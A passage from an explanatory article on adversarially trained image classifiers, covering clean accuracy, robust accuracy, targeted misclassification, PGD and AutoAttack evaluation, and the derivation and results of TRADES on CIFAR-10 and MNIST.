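# Clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and targeted misclassification in adversarially trained models

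## What do clean accuracy, robust accuracy and targeted misclassification mean?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm slightly alters the images to make the model more likely to get them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The resulting models are much more accurate than ordinary ones on images an attacker has altered (robust accuracy), but usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images (clean accuracy). An attacker can still sometimes push them into one particular wrong answer (targeted misclassification). A model's score on one of these three measures does little to determine its scores on the others.

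### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image x and computes one score for each class. These scores are its logits, and z(x, c) below stands for the logit of class c. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The model's answer is simply the class with the largest logit:

C(x) = the class c for which z(x, c) is largest

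One can picture every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where regions meet, so that two logits tie for first place. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that land in the region of their correct label, y. (Some papers say natural or standard accuracy.)

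Most of the numbers in this literature come from a few collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 consists of colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, which makes them much harder to classify. The usual version of ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and studies of linear spam filters in 2004 among the early known instances. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to build such inputs for neural networks by following gradients. The changes can be too small for the human eye to detect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,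 made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### What the attacker may change

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would be correct to label it a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that nobody can falsify the claim without one.

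For images, the limit on capabilities is nearly always a perturbation budget, ε. If δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, the attacker must keep its size, ‖δ‖, at or below ε. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

- ℓ∞ norm: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2 norm: the square root of the summed squared changes, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR is 8/255. Image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by the full amount at once.

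The customary ℓ2 budget on CIFAR is 0.5. An attacker who spreads this evenly over the whole image can change each value by only about 2.3 steps, but one who concentrates it on a single value can shift that value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget would forbid. Moving every value by the full 8 steps that the ℓ∞ budget allows gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, so a robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without knowing which budget was used.

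*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses thresholds established in the literature, including 4/255 for ImageNet, and says that researchers chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. This is a claim about human perception, and the mathematics of the norm doesn't guarantee that it holds.

The norm-bounded threat model also simplifies how attackers behave. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited", since someone writing malware has no reason to keep the changes small as long as the program still does its damage. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 inputs that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues argue that small perturbations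 are still worth studying because a model that fails under such a narrow threat will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, and how steeply. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just the label. Even with this limited access, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

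An attacker without full access to a model can also use a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and submits the resulting images to the real one. This often works because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

Researchers mostly evaluate defences in the white-box setting because an attacker with full knowledge can do anything that one with less knowledge can. Robustness to white-box attackers therefore implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

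### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong label, t, that the attacker chose in advance.

Untargeted: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that C(x + δ) ≠ y

Targeted: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that C(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y

Which of these matters depends on the application. For example, an attacker who wants malware to pass a scanner needs the scanner to label it "benign", and gains nothing if the scanner labels a harmless file as malware.

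Labels change in jumps, so there is no gradient to follow in either problem as it stands. Attackers substitute a smooth loss function L(x, c), usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives class c a low probability. The two problems become:

Untargeted: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The standard way of solving them is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, write out the two versions for the ℓ∞ norm, and they differ only in a sign and a label:

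Untargeted step: x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))]

Targeted step: x′ ← Π[x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t))]

x′ is the image under attack, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back inside the budget around the original image. Su and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so four steps in the same direction reach the edge. They note that either version can reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 0%.

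The logical relation between the two goals is worth setting out exactly. Let r(x, t) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model answer t, and r(x) the size of the smallest change that makes it answer anything wrong. Every wrong answer is some particular class, so

r(x) = the smallest of the values r(x, t), over all classes t other than y

If the budget is smaller than r(x), it is also smaller than every r(x, t), so an input that is safe from every untargeted attack is also safe from every targeted one. If the budget is large enough to cause a misclassification, it is large enough to reach at least one target. But a large r(x, t) for one target does not mean that r(x, t) is large for the others. It might be almost impossible to make a model classify a picture of a cat as a "truck" and very easy to make it classify the same picture as a "dog".

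*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states the same relation in terms of logits. It defines an input as robust against target t if z(x + δ, y) − z(x + δ, t) is at least zero for every allowed δ, and as having untargeted robustness if this holds for every t. The condition for a single target is slightly stricter than necessary, because the logit for t might exceed the correct class's logit while a third class has a higher logit than both, in which case the model would not predict t. This discrepancy disappears when the condition covers all classes.

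Their measurements also show how much the required change can depend on the target class. On a small CIFAR network, the ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 0.101 to reach the runner-up class, 0.264 to reach a random class, and 0.310 to reach the class the model rated least likely. A budget of 0.2 would therefore be about twice the average needed for the runner-up, but less than the average needed for a random class. On a larger ImageNet network, the corresponding averages were 0.206, 0.528 and 0.661.

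Because of this spread, the claim that a model "resists targeted attacks" is ambiguous. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. They also describe an untargeted attack as a substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result, one that needs less computation but is often less accurate. The logical relation between targeted and untargeted success holds for all the changes that exist within the budget, but an actual search can miss some of them, so a targeted search sometimes finds a flip that an untargeted search on the same image missed.

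### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Certified methods prove lower bounds, but these often fall well short of the true value.

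The looseness of the upper bound varies widely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives a fairly ordinary case, in which a CIFAR-10 network scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks at the same budget of 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap for a defence that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and did not rely on adversarial training. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under the standard attacks and about 11% under an attack tailored to it. The cause was gradient masking, meaning that the defence's gradients did not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples, so attacks that followed them failed to find examples that existed.

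A bug in the evaluation code can also make an upper bound wrong, because an attack that exceeds the permitted perturbation size can make a model look worse than it is. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, and the team had to correct its figures.

The usual answer to these problems is AutoAttack, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced as a minimum test for new defences. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and the other targeted with a different loss function. The third, FAB, is also targeted and looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. An image counts as broken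 if any of the four succeeds. The targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for eight. The drop was small for the standard examples of adversarial training. The 2018 model of Madry and colleagues, which set the pattern for the method, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and a model trained with TRADES, the best-known variant, fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

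RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models at the fixed budgets given above. Its organisers exclude models with zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without removing the vulnerability. They also accept results from tailored attacks and flag suspicious cases. One model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack was much more effective against it than the white-box attacks, which should not happen if the white-box attacks are working properly. Thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered the model's robust accuracy to 7.40%.

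### Two puzzles

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench entries. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under perturbations of up to 8/255. It misclassifies 6.4% of test images without an attack, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify roughly another 18%.

The clean figure is puzzling because ordinary models do better. Bunzel finds a similar gap, on average, on every RobustBench track he examined. The definitions don't require this gap. As long as no two images with different correct labels can be altered into the same image within the budget, some classifier could label every image and all its permitted alterations correctly, and it would score 100% on both clean and robust accuracy.

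The other puzzle is which wrong classes an attacker can force on the images that remain vulnerable. Each can be forced into at least one, but robust accuracy does not show which or how many. Suppose the robust accuracy of 75.28% were exact, and an attacker with a perfect search picked a random target from the nine wrong classes for each image. The attacker would succeed on about 2.7% of images if every vulnerable image had only one reachable class, and on 24.7% if every wrong class were reachable. The usual form of adversarial training rewards the model for keeping the correct label and treats all wrong labels the same, so it is far from obvious where in that range a model will fall, or why an attacker should still be able to choose the label at all.

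## How do adversarial training and TRADES make a model robust?

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ, the adjustable weights of the network, that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the search but changed the quantity. For each image, they used the highest loss that any permitted change could cause. Writing E for the average over the data, the two objectives are:

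Ordinary training: min over θ of E[ L(x, y) ]

Adversarial training: min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack from the previous section, and the outer minimisation is training. Problems of this min-max form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that p exceeds one half and the model's answer is right. If the inner maximum for an image is below this threshold, no change within the budget can fool the model, even one made by an attack not yet invented.

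Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, though, so in practice training relies on an attack that approximates it.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, one step of their training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image, raising the loss for its correct label.
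3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with their correct labels, and adjust θ by gradient descent to lower it.
4. Discard the attacked images. When an image comes up again, the attack starts afresh from a new random point, against the network as it then stands.

In the previous section's example, the attacker can move the red value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. Suppose PGD's random start puts it at 125, where the gradient of the loss with respect to this value is slightly positive, so raising the value would make the model do worse. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it adds the full step of 2, giving 127. If the gradient is still positive at the next step, the value goes to 129, which is outside the budget, and the projection Π puts it back at 128. By the third step the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in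 which case the value drops to 126.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient because, over a short distance, the loss changes by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient for value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. If each δᵢ can be at most α in size, this sum is largest when δᵢ is +α wherever gᵢ is positive and −α wherever gᵢ is negative. A pixel value with a tiny gradient should therefore move as far as one with a large gradient.

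### A linear classifier with two features

For a linear classifier this approximation is exact, and one can solve the inner problem with pencil and paper. The classifier computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example with label y is y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is right. The attacker's best move is to shift every feature by ε in the direction that hurts, which takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin for each feature. Adding these up gives

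worst-case margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to explain why images are so vulnerable. The total shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range.

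A dataset from Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two examples, A = (0.5, 0.25) and B = (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and a budget of ε = 0.25. (Adding their mirror images, (−0.5, −0.25) and (−0.5, −0.5), with label −1 would not change which classifier is best.) Only the direction of w affects the answers, so it is enough to compare weight vectors of length 1. Ordinary training tends towards the direction with the largest clean margin on the closest example, which works out as (0.894, 0.447). Adversarial training tends towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin, which is (1, 0). On example A the two compare like this:

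| | Ordinary: w = (0.894, 0.447) | Robust: w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 0.559 | 0.500 |
| Attacker's reduction, 0.25 × ‖w‖₁ | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| Worst-case margin | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| Budget at which the margin reaches zero | 0.417 | 0.500 |

The robust classifier ignores the second feature. On A this feature is 0.25, so the attacker can reduce it to zero, and any weight on it increases the clean margin and the attacker's reduction of that margin by the same amount. The first feature keeps half its value under attack. Ignoring the second feature lowers the clean margin but helps if the budget rises to, say, 0.45. The ordinary classifier then gets A wrong under attack, while the robust one still gets it right.

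Gradient descent reaches this solution gradually. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), each example increases a positive weight wⱼ in proportion to yxⱼ − ε, the part of the feature that the attacker can't remove. For A, this is 0.25 for the first weight and zero for the second. For B, it is 0.25 for both, so the second weight grows at first. But each example's effect shrinks as its worst-case margin grows, and B's soon exceeds A's, so A eventually contributes most of the update.

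Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the robust direction if a linear classifier can still separate the examples under attack. Convergence can be very slow. On this dataset, the distance from the robust direction after t steps shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. For comparison, the ordinary direction is 0.46 away from the robust one.

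The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, but here the term sits inside the loss function. Once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin, the loss is nearly flat and the penalty has almost no effect, whereas ordinary weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. This difference had a large effect when Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set.

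In the linear case, the outcome also depends on how the model and the attacker take turns. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied adversarial training in which each side in turn plays its best response to the other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier choosing between robust and non-robust features, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

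### Why deep networks need several attack steps

For a linear model, a single step of size ε finds the worst change. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same single step to neural networks, as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", training an MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses reduced its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Clean error also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in the first comparison, so adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. As a control, a network was trained on random noise that moved each pixel up or down by ε, and its error on FGSM images was still 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out when the network adds them up, so training on noise of the same size does little to prepare the model for an attacker who chooses changes that reinforce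 each other.

Single-step adversarial training fails on harder problems. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, a single-step attack. The network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of clean images, but 0.0% of PGD images. They explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network can overfit to them.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied it by moving images along the FGSM direction by different amounts. A network trained with changes of 8/255 could have high accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. It had learned to resist changes of certain sizes but was still vulnerable to smaller ones. They address this by varying the step size during training. People still use single-step methods because multi-step training is slow. Each PGD step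 requires its own gradient computation, and full adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

PGD is only an approximation. To test how good it is, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. AutoAttack later lowered their CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by only three percentage points, which suggests that the conjecture was roughly right for this model.

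Step 3 above, the outer step, treats the attacked image as fixed, although adjusting θ also changes which attack is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions defined as a maximum. If exactly one change δ is worst, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is the gradient of the loss at that δ, so step 3 moves θ in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. They added a corollary stating that when several changes tie for worst, the gradient at any one of them also gives such a direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary.

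When several changes tie for worst, following the gradient for just one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose the model has two parameters and two changes tie for worst, with loss gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Following the first gradient moves θ in the direction (−1, −2), which lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the worst case gets worse however small the step is. Moving in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for directions that lower all the tied losses, but they concede that PGD training still gives better results on networks with the usual components, and that current theory can't explain why.

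### What Mądry and colleagues achieved

On CIFAR-10, the wide network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, but only 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised accuracy under the same attack to 45.8%. On MNIST, where the perturbation budget was much larger (0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), the adversarially trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested.

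The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. A filter like this multiplies a pixel by a constant, subtracts another constant and sets any negative result to zero. Any pixel that starts more than ε below the threshold therefore gives zero whatever the attacker does to it. Since most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, thresholding removes much of the attack while leaving the digit almost intact.

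The network learned these filters during adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, it misclassified every test image under a PGD attack. So thresholding can't fully explain the robustness, and the later layers of the adversarially trained network must have learned something useful too.

### How TRADES divides up the error

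A model can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already get the clean image wrong, or it may get the clean image right but only just, so that a permitted change carries it over the decision boundary. Mądry's objective handles both with a single loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

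Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The equation holds exactly because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, so every clean mistake also counts as a robust mistake. Boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For the top RobustBench model in the previous section, this is about 18%, the share of additional images that the model misclassifies under AutoAttack.

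The equation doesn't by itself imply a trade-off, since a model could reduce its boundary error without changing its natural error. However, Zhang and colleagues construct an artificial data distribution on which the classifier with the lowest natural error has a robust error of 100%. The equation makes it possible to give the two kinds of error different weights.

### The bound behind the method

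Errors, like labels, change in jumps, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with a surrogate loss that changes gradually. Their Theorem 3.1 relates this surrogate to the real errors for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The model's score f(x) has the right sign when f(x)y is positive, where y is the true label. The surrogate φ maps this product to a penalty, as in the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0).

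The theorem requires φ to be "classification-calibrated". Consider an input for which one label is more likely than the other. If the model has to favour the less likely label, the lowest average penalty it can achieve must be strictly higher than if it were free to choose. Without this condition, minimising the surrogate could lead to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. The hinge and logistic losses both satisfy it. For any such φ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, and for any λ > 0,

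R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x′)f(x)/λ) ]

The left side is the robust error minus R*_nat, the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. R_φ(f) is the model's average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ depends on the choice of φ and converts between surrogate loss and actual error. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ.

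The proof has four steps:

1. Split the robust error into natural and boundary error, and subtract R*_nat from both sides.
2. Bound the excess natural error by ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ), a result that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006.
3. Replace the boundary error with the share of all inputs, right or wrong, on which some permitted change flips the model's answer. This can only make it larger.
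4. A flip means that f(x′) and f(x) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least 1. Averaging the largest φ within the budget therefore gives at least the share of inputs that can flip.

Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as the tightest possible that holds for every distribution and every classifier. Their Theorem 3.2 supports this with a distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the two sides are nearly equal. This shows that the bound is tight in the worst case, but it may still be loose for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier in the proof gives the same answer for every input, so it has no decision boundary and no boundary error. The example is therefore very weak evidence of how well the new term tracks boundary error when there is some.

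They also checked the bound on a real task, telling 1s from 3s in MNIST with a budget of 0.1. The bound exceeded the true value by between 0.0059 and 0.0068, which they call very small. That gap is small in absolute terms, but robust accuracy in these runs was around 99.4%, so the true value was only about 0.006 and the bound was roughly twice as large.

### The TRADES loss

The method that came out of this analysis is TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization). For more than two classes, its objective is

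min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is now the full list of class probabilities. The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The stability term, L(f(x), f(x′)), measures how far an attack can move the model's probabilities away from their clean values. A larger 1/λ puts more emphasis on stability.

The step from theorem to method is partly heuristic, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem covers only two classes, and they drop the function ψ⁻¹ for simplicity, leaving it to the choice of λ to make up for this. Later work usually writes β for 1/λ and measures stability with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does:

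KL(p‖q) = the sum over classes c of p(c) · ln(p(c)/q(c))

Here p is the list of probabilities the model gives for the clean input, and q is the list it gives for the attacked input. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

The main difference is that Mądry's loss compares the attacked prediction with the true label, whereas TRADES compares it with the model's own clean prediction. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the probabilities cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and deer 0.1, and under attack they become cat 0.4, dog 0.5 and deer 0.1. Mądry's loss on the attacked image is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. For TRADES, the accuracy term is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and the divergence is 0.21, so with 1/λ = 6 the total is 0.36 + 6 × 0.21, or about 1.61.

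Both the clean and the attacked probabilities depend on θ, so training can reduce the divergence by moving either towards the other. It can therefore lower the loss by making the model less confident in its prediction on the clean image. If 1/λ is large enough, the loss is lowest when the model gives every image the same probabilities, which no attack can change but which are useless for classification. The accuracy term is included to prevent this.

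Now suppose that the picture with these same probabilities was really of a dog. The model's clean answer, cat, is wrong, and the change happens to correct it, so an attacker following Mądry's loss would not choose this change. But the stability term is still 0.21, and training on it pulls the attacked prediction back towards cat. *Robust Alignment* (2026) criticises TRADES for pushing the clean and attacked predictions together whether or not the clean one is correct. The problem comes from step 3 of the proof, where the bound stops distinguishing between inputs that the model gets right and inputs that it gets wrong. The accuracy term pulls the clean prediction towards dog, so for such images the two parts of the loss work against each other.

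### The algorithm, line by line

Zhang and colleagues start from a network with random or pre-trained weights and repeat the following steps until training converges. The numbers are the settings they used for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

1. Read a batch of 128 images.
2. For each image x, set x′ = x + 0.001 · n, where n is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
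3. Update x′ ten times by the rule x′ ← Π[x′ + 0.007 · sign(∇L(f(x), f(x′)))], where the gradient is with respect to x′ and Π keeps x′ within 0.031 of x.
4. Compute L(f(x), y) + L(f(x), f(x′))/λ for each image, average over the batch, and take one gradient step on θ with a learning rate of 0.1.

The budget of 0.031 is almost exactly 8/255, and ten steps of 0.007 are enough to cross it more than twice.

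The attack can't start without the noise on line 2, even though the noise is only about a quarter of one brightness level. At x′ = x, the clean and attacked predictions are the same, so the stability term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, which would also be zero, so x′ would stay where it was for all ten steps. A tiny random displacement makes the gradient non-zero, and each value then moves by the full 0.007, however small the gradient is. Mądry and colleagues also start from a random point, but their purpose is to attack different parts of the allowed region each time. Their loss compares the prediction with the true label, so its gradient is not generally zero at the clean image.

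The inner attack on line 3 is untargeted. It searches for the change that moves the probabilities furthest, without using the correct label. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, includes it under the name TPGD and lets users run it on images without supplying labels. Because the attack doesn't need labels, the stability term can also use unlabelled images.

### The original results

To test the effect of λ, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of 1/λ. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with the same perturbation budget as in training. Boundary error here is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

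| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises at every step down the table, but the later steps gain far less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises robust accuracy by more than 11. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39, which is about as large as the variation between training runs. Boundary error still falls at this end of the table, but natural error rises almost as fast, so their total barely improves.

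The main TRADES experiments used WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network of the type Mądry and colleagues had used. Ordinary training gave it a clean accuracy of 95.29%. With TRADES at 1/λ = 6, clean accuracy was 84.92% and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.61%. At 1/λ = 1, they were 88.64% and 49.14%. The model released by Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack. TRADES at 1/λ = 1 beat it on both measures, so some of the advantage came from a better training method rather than from accepting lower clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 increased natural error by 3.7 points and reduced boundary error by 11.2 points.

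These 2019 figures were measured under PGD. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy at 1/λ = 6 only from 56.61% to 56.43%. But AutoAttack later lowered the same TRADES model's robust accuracy to about 53%, and the best attack on the leaderboard that Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept for the model lowered it slightly further, to 52.92%.

TRADES also did well against attacks its designers had not chosen. It came first among about 2,000 submissions in the robust model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers could see only the predicted labels. The average ℓ2 change they needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. The winning entry in the targeted attack track also used a TRADES model, as the substitute model for a transfer attack.

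On MNIST, clean accuracy fell far less as robustness increased. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. In a separate experiment with a larger network and a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy was 99.50% with ordinary training and 99.48% with TRADES, which also reached 96.07% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy falls less on MNIST because the task is easier. The thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found suggest a more specific reason. A network can remove most of a small change to a nearly black-and-white digit without losing the digit, but in a colour photograph, brightness differences of the size an attacker can make may also help distinguish a cat from a dog.

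## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

In the experiments above, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about 8 points of clean accuracy to adversarial training, and the TRADES network lost about 10 at its more robust setting. Both figures compare a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture. Most papers on robust models don't report that comparison, so readers have to find an ordinary model themselves, and the apparent loss of accuracy depends heavily on which one they pick.

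In the ImageNet results that RobustBench publishes with its software on PyPI, a robust ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 64.02%, which is 12.5 points below the 76.52% of an ordinary ResNet-50. Comparing models with different architectures can hide this loss. The most robust model in the list, a Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 78.62%, higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is a large vision transformer, while ResNet-50 is a smaller and older network.

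### Which ordinary model to compare with

Bunzel calculated the cost for all 186 robust models in VanillaBench. ("Vanilla" is his word for ordinary training.) He subtracted a reference accuracy from each model's clean accuracy, using several references in turn:

- the best ordinary model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results for each dataset
- the median ordinary model on the same site, and the median of its top ten
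- the best ordinary model published by the year in which the robust model appeared
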